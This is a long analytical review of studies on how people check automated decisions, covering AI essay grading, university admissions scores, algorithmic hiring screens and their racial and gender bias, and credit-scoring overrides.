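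Mathew, Taher and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Do Not Grade Essays Like Humans*, found that GPT and Llama models gave higher scores than human raters to short or underdeveloped essays, and lower scores to longer essays with small language mistakes. This seems to conflict with the Cambridge finding that models overvalue length, although Mathew and colleagues used weaker models and much shorter texts by schoolchildren and learners of English. In both studies, weak work tended to get too much credit, and pupils do not appeal against scores that are too high.

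### Greek teachers and a wrong 5

Goulas and colleagues tested how teachers respond to harsh and lenient errors in suggested marks. In an online survey, 1,339 Greek teachers each saw a pupil's answers to an exercise in their own subject and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, then entered the mark they thought fair. About half of the teachers saw a pupil who had four of five answers right and deserved an 8, while the rest saw one who had a single answer right and deserved a 2. The survey randomly attributed the 5 to a colleague or to an algorithm. It also showed which answers were right, so teachers could work out the fair mark by counting.

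| Fair mark | Who suggested the 5 | Average distance of the teachers' marks from the fair mark | Share of the 3-point error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Colleague | 1.384 | 54% |
| 8 | Algorithm | 1.584 | 47% |
| 2 | Colleague | 1.930 | 36% |
| 2 | Algorithm | 1.813 | 40% |

When the 5 was too harsh, teachers corrected less of the error if they thought an algorithm had given the grade. After adjusting for subject, county and the teachers' backgrounds, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.300 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the error that remained when the grade was attributed to a colleague. The unadjusted difference was 0.200 points, or 14%. With random assignment, adjustment should change the estimate very little, so this gap makes the size of the effect less certain than its direction.

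When the 5 was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. The adjusted estimate was −0.108 points, but the interval of −0.63 to 0.41 does not exclude an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues report, however, that the label's effect differed significantly between harsh and lenient marks when they analysed all the teachers together.

The label seems to matter less than the error that remained in all four groups. Teachers could find the fair mark by counting to four, but on average they left between 46% and 64% of the error in place. We can't tell from the averages whether some teachers kept the wrong mark or most compromised. Among those who saw a colleague's harsh 5, the average would be the same if 46% kept it and the rest entered an 8, or if all of them entered about 6.6.

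No group marked the exercise without a suggested mark, so it is unclear how much of the remaining error the suggestions caused. Some teachers may not have counted all five answers equally. Others may dislike giving any pupil a 2, which would help to explain why the lenient marks stayed further from the fair one. Every suggested mark was also wrong, so a teacher who distrusted all of them would have done well. The experiment therefore provides evidence about the catch rate but not about the false override rate.

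The same researchers have registered a trial, *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025), that would address both problems. They plan to have about 1,500 teachers mark short pieces of work with no suggestion, with an AI's suggestion, or with an AI's suggestion and a brief explanation. Some suggestions will be right and others wrong. The registry lists no results so far.

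#### Why teachers let the algorithm's harsh marks stand

After entering a mark, teachers rated the source of the suggested 5 on ability, fairness, good intentions and responsibility, and said whether they understood the reasoning. Goulas and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect a particular opinion accounts for. For harsh marks, perceived ability accounted for 0.218 of the 0.300-point effect, or 73%, and perceived responsibility for 0.143, or 47%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the opinions overlap and the study analysed each one separately.

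Goulas and colleagues' conclusion that teachers accepted the harsh mark because they thought the algorithm competent does not fit well with the ratings. Teachers rated the algorithm as less able than the colleague even when the mark was harsh, though by a smaller margin than when it was lenient. If teachers defer more to graders they consider able, they should have deferred less to the algorithm than to the colleague. The order of the questions is also a problem, because a teacher who has just left a 5 in place has a reason to describe its source as competent. Goulas and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they call the evidence suggestive.

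The effect for harsh marks was larger among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, humanities teachers and those who rated themselves good with technology. It was close to zero in the opposite groups. Some of the intervals overlap, so the pattern is tentative, but it does not suggest that staff who are comfortable with technology make better reviewers. The teachers were affected even though they were sceptical of AI grading on average, with a mean willingness to let AI grade of −1.03 on a scale from −5 to 5.

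Goulas and colleagues argue that if teachers miss such visible errors, they will miss subtler ones more often. That is plausible, but the survey took a median of seven minutes, the pupil was fictitious and the only reward was a 50-cent donation to charity. Teachers might count the answers more carefully if they had to hand the work back to a real pupil, or not count them at all if they had ninety scripts to finish.

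### Admissions officers and two scores for the same applicant

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, studied real admissions decisions at a highly selective US university. In the 2022 round, the university gave its officers a computed score from 1 to 10 with each of 19,545 applications. The score showed which tenth of the pool an applicant fell into, ranked by predicted chance of admission. The university had stopped requiring test scores and wanted help deciding which files to read first. It set no cut-off, and officers made every decision.

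To test whether a better score would get the same applicant admitted more often, the researchers built two models with the same method and nearly the same accuracy, training one on a single year of past decisions and the other on two years. The models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. For each applicant, the officers saw the score from one model, chosen at random, and did not know which model had produced it. The researchers could not simply compare applicants with high and low scores, because stronger applicants receive both better scores and more offers, and it would have been unethical to lower some people's scores on purpose.

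Suppose that one model gives an applicant a 7 and the other gives a 4. The officers see the 7 or the 4, and nobody can observe what they would have done with the other score. But among thousands of such applicants, those with the higher score on display are on average just like those with the lower one. Any difference in admission rates beyond chance must come from the score. Lee and colleagues call this difference algorithmic sensitivity:

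admission rate when officers see the higher score − admission rate when they see the lower score

It covers only the applicants on whom the models disagree, because the others get the same score either way. It also needs no definition of a correct decision, which suits admissions, where a university pursues several aims at once.

Officers admitted about 4.4% of applicants when they saw the higher score and about 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The difference was 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33. The 95% interval is therefore

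0.42 ± 1.96 × 0.33, or about −0.2 to +1.1 points.

The interval includes zero, so Lee and colleagues did not detect any influence. Their experiment does rule out large effects, such as officers admitting 8% of applicants with the higher score on display and 4% of the others. But a rise of 1.1 points, the top of the interval, on a base of 4% would still improve an applicant's chances by about a quarter. If officers had seen the higher score for the roughly 7,150 applicants whose lower score was displayed, they might have made 30 more offers, assuming there were enough places. The interval runs from 16 fewer offers to 76 more.

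The scores also did not differ by much. Where the models disagreed, the average gap was about two points on the ten-point scale, so the result is weak evidence of what would happen if a fault turned a 9 into a 2. Lee and colleagues checked whether the effect grew with the gap and found no consistent pattern. However, half of the effects in that breakdown have the opposite sign from the one implied by the admission rates printed beside them. Those rates imply that showing the higher score raised admission by about 1.7 percentage points among the 6,093 applicants with a gap of two or three, and lowered it by about 4.3 percentage points among the 462 with a gap of five. A real effect should grow with the gap, so these differences may be chance, but the increase at gaps of two and three is a reason to keep the question open.

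Lee and colleagues offer two explanations for their result. Officers may have paid little attention to the score, or they may have used it but treated a 6 and a 7 as much the same. The experiment cannot show which is right. If officers ignored the score, it did no harm but was of little use. Lee and colleagues call the scores consequential inputs because admission rates rose with the score on display. But the models predict admission from the university's past decisions, so rates would rise with the score even if no officer looked at it.

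The experiment also cannot show whether seeing a score changes decisions, because every file came with one. And if both models score the same applicant too low, perhaps because neither had access to recommendation letters, swapping their scores does not show whether an officer would notice.

### Exams that people mark without seeing the machine's score

Large exam programmes often hide the machine's score from human markers. In Texas, an automated engine scores the written answers in the state's standardised tests, known as STAAR, and people then mark some of the same answers. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, these markers do not see the engine's score, and their score becomes final. But in spring 2024, the engine alone scored 72.2% of 9.69 million answers in reading and language arts.

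About 10% of answers, chosen at random, go to a person so that staff can monitor the engine. Others go because the engine has low confidence in its score or because the answer is unusual in some way. Very short answers automatically get a zero, and no person checks them. If the engine confidently gives an ordinary-looking answer the wrong score, there is therefore only about a one in ten chance that a person reads it before the results come out.

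After that, somebody has to object. Parents and school districts can ask for a person to rescore a test. The request costs $50 if the score stays the same, and the score cannot go down. The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) gives the following results:

| Rescoring requests | Tests submitted | Share that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas, 2024 | More than 4,600 | About 43% rose |
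| Dallas, 2025 | 5,420 | 35% rose |
| Dallas third grade, 2025 | About 450 | 85% rose |
| All of Texas, 2025, as of late July | About 21,600 | 28% changed |

At one Dallas high school, 22 of 59 rescored tests received higher scores, and seven pupils went from failing their English exam to passing it. Some of them no longer had to take a remedial class.

The percentages are not the engine's error rate, because districts pick tests that look underscored and some of those had human scores to begin with. Because rescoring can only raise a score, ordinary disagreement between markers also produces increases. If two equally good markers agree on 60% of essays, and the second is as likely to score higher as lower on the rest, a second marking would raise 20% of the scores. In July 2025, a Texas court rejected a lawsuit over the automated scoring partly on these grounds. Chief Justice Scott Brister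 wrote that rescoring can show whether the engine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which of them was right.

The third-grade results are harder to explain this way. Random disagreement alone would raise at most half of the scores. Careful selection by the district could increase that share, but nearly 40% of the Dallas third-grade tests gained at least 4 points on a ten-point scale. Differences that large suggest a problem with how the engine or its scoring guide handled that year's third-grade answers.

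State officials emphasise that few scores changed. About 6,200 did, or about 0.2% of more than 3 million reading tests, but people had requested rescores for only 0.7% of the tests. Dallas accounted for a quarter of the requests, and at $50 for every unchanged score it would have owed about $176,000. The principal of the Dallas high school thought that few parents there would risk the fee. The number of errors found therefore depended partly on which districts were willing to pay.

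Texas has since begun to rescore some tests without waiting for a request. In *Automatic ECR Rescoring for Students One Point from the Next Performance Level*, the Texas Education Agency announced that people would rescore the essays of students who had missed a higher level by one point, starting with the December 2025 exams. This will help those whose scores were wrongly low, and it removes the fee as an obstacle. It doesn't cover students who passed by one point because an essay was marked too generously.

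Scoring errors also arise outside automated essay scoring. The Texas Tribune reported in September 2026 that Texas had reviewed short typed answers, such as a number or a phrase, in more than 1.6 million exams. About 27,000 of the exams (1.7%) gained points. Officials said the automated engine had scored none of the regraded answers. The state found these errors by checking systematically, and there were more than four times as many of them as there were changes from requests in 2025.

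#### How Massachusetts found 1,400 wrong scores

In Massachusetts, a person also reads 10% of the essays that AI scores in the state's MCAS exams. In 2025, a technical fault gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays (Boston.com, *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*, 2025). An elementary school teacher in Lowell noticed that pupils' preliminary scores did not match their essays and told the principal and the district. An assistant superintendent reread three of the essays. Two of the scores were off by one and two points, and the third essay had received 0 out of 7 but deserved a 6. The testing contractor then investigated and rescored the affected essays, which came from 145 districts.

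If people read the usual 10% of the faulty essays, they read about 140. Yet the education department says it learned of the fault while districts were checking their preliminary results. This is probably because 140 unusual scores among 75,000 double-marked essays, or about one in 500, are easy to mistake for normal disagreement between markers. Checking a 10% sample is a good way to detect that an engine is too harsh overall, but it directly corrects only about one in ten scattered errors unless someone investigates the largest discrepancies and finds their cause. The Lowell teacher had an advantage over anyone monitoring averages because the teacher could compare the scores with their own pupils' work.

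Appeals can turn up much less than this. In *AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes*, Heinrich, Baily and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to grade most of 3,080 short answers by university students. Students asked for a human regrade of only 1.41% of the answers, or about 43. Only one request led to a significant change, and it concerned a mistake a person had made when copying the AI's output into the university's system. The small number of requests may mean that the grades were good. But a regrade could also lower a student's grade, and no student complained of receiving too many points. People in Texas had much less reason not to appeal, because a score could not fall and a district could cover the cost.

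### Teaching assistants who see the AI's judgment

Reviewers in the Texas and Massachusetts programmes mark whole answers from scratch. FeedbackWriter, a program for university courses, instead shows the reviewer an AI's assessment of each item in the marking guide. Lu, Ju and colleagues tested it in a University of Michigan economics course with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants (*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, 2026). GPT-4o assessed whether an essay met each item, such as explaining that buyers and sellers share the burden of a tax. The program highlighted the relevant sentences, and the teaching assistant could reverse the assessment with a click.

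The assistants approved 88.7% of the AI's judgments and changed the other 2,747 (11.3%). To check the AI's accuracy, Lu and colleagues had an expert judge 2,100 items in 60 essays, and the expert disagreed with the AI on about 15% of the items. If that rate held for all the essays, the assistants caught at most about 73% of the AI's errors, which assumes that every change they made was correct. Some of the changes were probably wrong, and nobody compared individual changes with the expert's verdicts, so the true catch rate could be much lower.

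On first drafts, assistants reversed about 4.7 of the AI's judgments per essay in the first assignment and 0.7 in the second. Lu and colleagues had swapped the groups in between, so different assistants used the AI for each assignment, and the drop does not show that assistants stopped checking over time. Lu and colleagues attribute it to a clearer marking guide, which made the AI's judgments more accurate. That explanation is reasonable, but they do not report the AI's accuracy for each assignment.

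In interviews, the assistants said they formed their own view before looking at the AI's. They also found the AI stricter than they were and preferred that, because they could easily check a claim that something was missing but might skip over an item the AI had wrongly approved. This differs from the Greek survey, where teachers were more willing to leave a harsh mark unchanged if it came from an algorithm. The assistants had a highlighted passage to check for each judgment, whereas the Greek teachers had to reject a mark for the whole exercise. However, these are the assistants' own accounts, and nobody measured whether they caught more of the AI's harsh errors than its lenient ones.

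The assistants spent as much time on each essay with the AI as without it. With the AI, their students' revisions were half a standard deviation better, but the students did no better on a later test. An AI scorer that worked the same way as FeedbackWriter's AI had also rated the revisions, which may have favoured students who followed FeedbackWriter's suggestions. No students received the AI's feedback without an assistant's review, so the trial measured the effect of giving assistants the AI but not the effect of their review.

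### Why the teachers and the admissions officers differed

The Greek teachers corrected about half of an obvious error, while the admissions officers hardly reacted to the score they saw. These results are compatible because the experiments varied different things. Goulas and colleagues kept the mark at 5 and varied who had supposedly given it, whereas Lee and colleagues varied the score and kept the type of author the same. The second experiment therefore could not show whether the officers would have treated a colleague's score differently from a model's.

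A teacher's mark also records small shifts in opinion that an admissions decision does not. If a suggested 5 moves a teacher from 8 to 7, the data show the one-point change. A better score might make an admissions officer think slightly more of an applicant, but this appears in the data only if it turns a rejection into an offer. At a university that admitted about 5% of applicants, most were probably too far from an offer for a slight change of opinion to affect the decision.

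How the scores were displayed probably mattered too. The 5 was a complete mark on the teacher's own scale, so a teacher could accept it without further thought. An admissions officer who sees a 7 still has to choose between an offer and a rejection, and the university had presented the score only as a rough guide to which files deserved attention.

Officers could also draw on recommendation letters and on what the university wanted from the incoming class, while the Greek teachers had only a page of answers. That page was enough to work out the right mark, so a lack of evidence cannot explain why the teachers left so much of the error in place. Low stakes might explain it, since a wrong mark in the survey harmed nobody, whereas an officer's decision affected a real applicant.

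The Michigan assistants fall in between. Like the Greek teachers, they saw a ready-made answer on the scale they were using, but they were marking the work of real students who could ask for a regrade. They reversed about one judgment in nine. People shown a ready-made answer therefore do not always approve nearly everything, at least when they can see the evidence for each judgment and change the judgment with a click.

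## Recruiters reviewing automated candidate screening

Recruiters often see only some of the applications because software sorts them first, whereas the admissions officers decided on every application, whatever its score. More than 90% of US employers use algorithms to screen or rank applicants, according to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026).

### Applicants whom no recruiter sees

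Bommasani and colleagues obtained the records of pymetrics, a company that sold screening software to employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. After applying, each person played 12 or 16 online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each position, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 of the employer's current staff from those of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the software recommended anyone above 0.5. The employer then decided whom to interview.

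On average, the software recommended 58.2% of the applicants for a position. The average position drew 2,404 applications, so about 1,000 people got a "do not recommend". A recruiter who spent one minute on each of the 2,404 applications would need about 40 hours.

For this reason, Bommasani and colleagues count every "do not recommend" as a rejection, although their data do not include the employers' decisions. This may overstate rejections at some employers. Earlier research cited in their paper found that with fewer applications, people in the bottom half of the ranking still made the shortlist 18–31% of the time. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey by the careers site Resume Builder in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review, though that review may be no more than a click on a list of a thousand names.

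If recruiters read only the recommended applications, the signoff is a one-sided review of passes, and their catch rate for wrongful rejections is zero.

The pymetrics records also show a problem that recruiters could hardly notice case by case. US regulators look for hiring discrimination with a "four-fifths rule", which flags a selection procedure if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the most successful group's rate and the gap is statistically significant. Across all positions, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. But among the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.6% failed the test, and those positions received about 26% of all Black applicants' applications. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions failed, and those positions received about 15% of their applications. The same researchers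 calculate in Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) that 40,000 more applications from Black and Asian people would have advanced if the software had recommended them as often as the most favoured group.

Finding this pattern requires counting rejected applicants as well as recommended ones, and doing so separately for each position. A recruiter working through a shortlist does neither, and about 60% of the applicants had no race on record. Even with the full count, a recruiter could not tell which rejections were wrong, because Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the games predict job performance.

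Applying elsewhere may not help much either, because pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for other employers. Stanford HAI reports that 10% of people who submitted four applications got no recommendation. If each application had an independent 41.8% chance of failing, the figure would be about 3% (0.418⁴). Part of the gap may arise because people who fail keep applying. But when Bommasani and colleagues simulated people applying for other positions, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of failing everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

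*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) objects that a shared algorithm does not necessarily shut anyone out of every firm, because the pool of candidates changes as firms hire. If the software ranks applicants, the second-best person moves up once another firm has hired the best. This objection is weaker when the software uses a fixed cut-off, as pymetrics did, because a person who scores below it fails no matter who else has applied.

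### How closely people follow a biased recommendation

Wilson and colleagues tested whether people correct a racial bias when they can see all the candidates. Their 528 participants chose people to interview for 16 occupations, half low-status, such as housekeeper and usher, and half high-status, such as construction manager and nurse practitioner. For each job, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and pick three. Two CVs had names and club memberships that suggested a White man, and two suggested a Black, Asian or Hispanic man, depending on the participant's group. Other people had already rated these four work histories as about equally good. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any round in which a participant picked that person.

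Participants therefore had to pick two candidates from one racial group and one from the other. Each participant first chose without AI, then did three rounds, in random order, with simulated AI recommendations. In one round, the AI recommended one candidate from each group. In another, it was moderately biased, at rates based on either the racial preferences the researchers had measured in three language models or the reverse of those preferences. In the severely biased round, it recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table shows the estimated share of rounds in which participants picked both White candidates.

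| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One candidate from each group | 49% | 54% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderate bias towards non-White candidates | 25% | 23% |
| Severe bias towards White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Severe bias towards non-White candidates | 9% | 14% |

Wilson and colleagues summarise their findings by saying that people favour the AI's preferred group "up to 90% of the time". That figure applies only to high-status jobs when the AI was severely biased, and it held whichever group the AI preferred. When the AI was moderately biased, participants favoured White candidates about as often as it did.

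The 90% is also not an individual candidate's chance of an interview. When participants pick both White candidates, one of the other two still gets through. If participants pick both White candidates in a share *q* of rounds, the average chances are

White candidate: (1 + *q*)/2  
non-White candidate: (2 − *q*)/2

When *q* is 90%, the two chances are 95% and 55%, compared with about 75% for everyone without AI. The ratio of 55 to 95 is 0.58, far below four fifths. Even the moderate bias towards White candidates in high-status jobs gives a ratio of 0.71.

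This is not quite automation bias, because the four candidates were about equally good and nothing in their CVs contradicted the AI. Participants could follow it without choosing a weaker candidate. Each participant also saw only one severely biased recommendation, and a single recommendation of two White candidates is weak evidence that a tool is biased. The experiment therefore shows that people pass on a bias they cannot detect from the case in front of them, but not that they would follow the AI in choosing a weaker candidate. Still, a recruiter with hundreds of applications will face many near-ties, and a biased tool could favor the same group in most of them.

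Some participants seemed to resist bias that matched common stereotypes, such as favoring White candidates for high-status jobs. Those who said the recommendations were unimportant to them changed their choices by 4% on average when severe bias matched the stereotypes, and by 49% when it went against them. This comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs confirmation.

Half of the design concerned the implicit association test, which measures unconscious associations by how quickly people sort words and pictures. Some employers use it in bias training. Participants who took a test about race and status before choosing candidates were about 13% more likely to favour Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs, and about 13% less likely to favour Asian candidates for low-status ones. The effect of task order differed significantly between high- and low-status jobs, but none of the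 individual comparisons was significant. Wilson and colleagues suggest that the test makes people more resilient to biased AI. But the estimate averages over all the rounds, including those with no AI or a balanced one, so the test may have changed how people chose in general without making them more resistant to the AI.

The participants were US residents recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Few were likely to be professional recruiters, and 39% reported a little experience in hiring or managing staff. They earned $8.65 for about 25 minutes, whoever they picked. Before exclusions, they chose the unqualified candidate in 15% of rounds, which suggests that many were not reading closely. People who have to work with the new hire might take more care. But participants with hiring experience did not choose noticeably differently. *Human, Algorithm, or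 Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) also mentions an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when the AI was good.

### Professionals who knew that the software could discriminate

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, with 706 human resources professionals and 705 bankers in Italy and Germany. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan, invested it and decided how much to repay. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants, with their gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and chose one person from each pair to hire or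 lend to. The professionals earned more if one of their chosen applicants had done more sums or repaid more of the loan.

A third of the professionals chose without AI. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI that used all six characteristics and gave higher grades to men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI that left out gender and nationality. The researchers told the professionals which AI they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

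The warning made no detectable difference. Professionals were equally likely to follow either AI, and even when the AI gave one applicant a much better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The longer official account, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), compares the applicants professionals chose with those the AI recommended.

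| | Hiring: sums completed | Lending: repaid per 100 lent |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen without AI | 59.1 | 109.1 |
| Chosen with the generic AI | 59.9 | 109.8 |
| Recommended by the generic AI | 64.8 | 119.8 |
| Chosen with the fair AI | 59.9 | 107.2 |
| Recommended by the fair AI | 61.2 | 114.9 |

Having an AI did not help the professionals choose better applicants, and most would have earned more by following it every time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion. That explanation fits the results for the generic AI and both lending models. But people who ignored the fair hiring AI lost almost nothing, because the average applicant completed 61 sums. The models had also learned from the same 528 applicants, so they would probably be less accurate with new people.

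The professionals were reluctant to follow the AI, but its bias still affected their choices. Without AI, they chose the woman about 54% of the time when a man and a woman were otherwise alike. This preference came from the hiring decisions, as the bankers did not discriminate by gender and cared more about income. The researchers pooled hiring and lending to measure the AI's effect. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI. Choices also shifted towards men with the generic AI, though the two accounts differ on how far. The 2024 paper reports that the preference turned into discrimination against women. The detailed results in the 2025 report show less discrimination against men overall, and a clear reversal only among male professionals.

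The results for nationality were different. Without AI, people were about 3.5 percentage points less likely to choose an applicant from the other country when the choice was otherwise even. The generic AI made professionals less likely to choose Italians, and this effect was larger among Italian professionals, who had not been biased against Italians without it. The fair AI did not change the German professionals' bias against Italians.

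A reviewer who gives software only some weight can pass on its bias and keep their own. Suppose a recruiter would favour women by 4 percentage points without software, and gives the software a quarter of the weight in each decision. If the software favours neither sex, the recruiter still favours women by 3 points. If it favours men by 20 points, the result is

¾ × 4 − ¼ × 20 = −2

so the recruiter now favours men by 2 points. The software would have to get no weight to keep out its bias, and full weight to keep out the recruiter's. The experiment did not follow this simple average exactly, because the fair AI removed the whole lean towards women but none of the German bias against Italians. Even so, it shows that taking gender and nationality out of a model does not take them out of the final decision while reviewers can still see them.

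Gaudeul and colleagues found no sign that a fair AI helped prejudiced people discriminate more precisely. They had also worried that it might, by giving these people a neutral grade to adjust. Professionals' stated preferences about gender and nationality affected their choices about as much with either AI as without one.

These professionals seem to have followed the AI far less than the participants in Wilson and colleagues' study, who adopted most of its bias. The tasks probably explain much of the difference. When four candidates are equally good, a recommendation is an easy way to choose between them. The professionals saw applicants who differed in age, education, income and interview score, and they had their own views on what mattered. They were also hiring people to add up numbers for five minutes, which was an unusual task for them, and without AI they chose no better than at random.

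In both experiments, people were poor judges of how much the AI had influenced them. In Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, professionals who said they relied on the AI were no more likely than others to follow its grades. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, participants who called the recommendations poor still moved towards them in some conditions. An employer therefore cannot find out by asking its recruiters whether they are passing on a bias from the AI, and would have to compare their choices with and without it. Gaudeul and colleagues also held follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals, who generally put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

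### Recruiters who can search beyond the recommendations

Kaya and Bogers found a more encouraging result in real recruitment at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where one of them works. They analysed 58,765 vacancies that Jobindex recruiters handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, software recommends candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter can assess these recommendations or skip them, and then searches the database for more people to contact. The system hides candidates' names, photos and gender.

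Kaya and Bogers compared how often qualified women and men were among the selected candidates. Recruiters searching on their own produced a fairer balance than the AI's recommendations did, and recruiters who assessed the recommendations before searching produced the fairest balance. Unlike the people in the experiments, these recruiters could add candidates whom the software had ranked low, and they could not favour men or women directly because they did not know the candidates' gender.

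However, recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often based on how difficult the vacancy seemed or which industry it was in. A balanced list may have been easier to produce for those vacancies even without the AI. The study also covers only who was contacted, because Jobindex does not know who got the job. A fairer list does not necessarily contain better workers.

### Whether overrides pick better workers

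The best field evidence on the quality of overrides comes from an older study, *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015), which covered 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test of technical skills, personality, cognitive skills and fit for the job. An algorithm turned the answers into a green (best), yellow or red rating. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they preferred. After the firms introduced the test, 445 managers hired about 91,000 people from 400,000 applicants.

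The main measure of success was how long new workers stayed. This matters a great deal in such jobs because half of the workers left within 99 days, the first several weeks of which were paid training. Workers hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer than those hired without it. Managers therefore did better with the test than without it, but this does not show whether their overrides helped.

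For each person a manager hired, Hoffman and colleagues counted one exception for every better-rated applicant in the same pool who didn't get a job. They divided the total by the largest number of exceptions the manager could have made to get an exception rate. If three green applicants and two lower-rated yellow applicants compete for two jobs, a manager who hires one of each makes two exceptions, because two greens were passed over for the yellow. Hiring both yellows would have made six exceptions, three for each yellow, so this manager's exception rate is one third. The average rate across applicant pools was 22%.

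Managers who overrode the test's recommendations more often hired people who left sooner. An override rate one standard deviation higher was associated with stays about 6% shorter, even among managers at the same location with similar pools of applicants. The test also helped less where managers overrode it more. It lengthened stays by about 25% at locations with an average override rate, but by only about 9% at locations where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

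Managers were not assigned their exception rates at random. The data also do not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant because every green applicant had turned the job down would wrongly appear to have made an exception. But the result held when Hoffman and colleagues looked only at pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this should happen less often.

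The comparison between managers also cannot show that any particular override was wrong. To test that, Hoffman and colleagues looked at applicants whom a manager passed over one month but who were hired later. Once hired, greens and yellows who had been passed over for a red stayed about 14% and 12% longer than the red did. If managers had good reasons for their exceptions, the reds should have stayed longer. Greens passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no difference. The evidence against overrides is therefore much stronger when managers chose reds, the lowest-rated applicants.

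#### Were the managers looking for something else?

Managers who made more exceptions do not seem to have traded longer stays for more productive workers. Hoffman and colleagues examined output per hour, such as calls handled or tests graded, for 62,427 workers at six of the firms. Workers averaged 8.4 units an hour. A one standard deviation higher exception rate went with 0.11 fewer units, with a 95% interval from about 0.30 fewer to 0.08 more. Even at the top of that interval, the gain in hourly output would be less than 1%, which is a poor trade for stays about 6% shorter when every departure means training someone new.

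This answers the objection for speed, but not for other qualities a manager might value. Output per hour does not measure mistakes or how pleasant workers were to customers, and the figures cover only about a quarter of hires, all of whom had finished training. Neither measure shows whether the overrides made hiring fairer, for example by giving jobs to people whom the test underrated. The workers also did one simple task on their own, and the managers who hired them generally did not supervise them afterwards. Hoffman and colleagues expect managers' judgment to be more valuable in skilled jobs with more complex tasks.

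## Credit officers and the legal test of meaningful review

Lenders can check their overrides against whether the borrower repaid, which is a clearer outcome than employers have. But they have this information only for people who got a loan. Credit scoring has also forced courts and lawmakers to consider how much a person must contribute before a decision no longer counts as automated.

### From a score to a decision

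A credit score estimates how likely an applicant is to default, and the lender refuses applicants whose risk is above a cut-off. Suppose a loan earns the lender €80 if the borrower repays and costs it €520 if the borrower defaults. If *p* is the chance of default, the expected profit is

80(1 − *p*) − 520*p* = 80 − 600*p*

This is positive only when *p* is below about 13%. The lender will therefore refuse an applicant with a 20% risk, even though four out of five such applicants would repay.

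For the same reason, to break even, an officer who lends to people the software refused needs about 87% of them to repay, so being right on more than half of the overrides is not enough.

Many lenders refer borderline cases to a person. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, describes a traffic-light system in German banks. Green applications are approved, red ones are refused, and yellow ones go to a risk analyst, who reviews the finances and decides. The front-desk staff who meet the applicant can see the score but generally cannot change a green or red result. One adviser recalled a couple on parental leave who seemed to have no chance of a mortgage until a caseworker agreed to process their application manually. So the person who knows why a score is misleading may have to persuade someone else to override it.

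People may do worst on difficult cases, even though those seem the sensible ones to give them. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2025), in *Rise of the Machines*, report a randomised experiment in car lending in which an algorithm's loans had 6.8% lower default rates and 10.2% higher profits than those of human underwriters. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the algorithm did better on risky and complex ones. These underwriters worked in place of the algorithm, so an officer who can also see its score might do better.

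In *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues point out that people from groups with little or poor credit data are more likely to get uncertain predictions. If the lender sends those predictions to staff, these applicants wait longer, and their result depends more on which officer they get.

### Why refusals are hard to judge

Suppose the software approves 700 of 1,000 applicants, and an officer refuses 40 of those 700 and lends to 40 of the 300 it refused. The lender will eventually find out how many of the 40 extra borrowers default. If four do, their default rate is 10%, below the 13% cut-off, so those overrides made money. But the lender will never find out how many of the 40 people the officer refused would have repaid, even if 38 of them would have.

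The default rate can make bad refusals look good, because each refusal removes a possible default from the records. An officer who refused everyone would have no defaults. A fall in defaults after a lender introduces signoff is therefore weak evidence that the officers chose well, unless they lent about as much as before.

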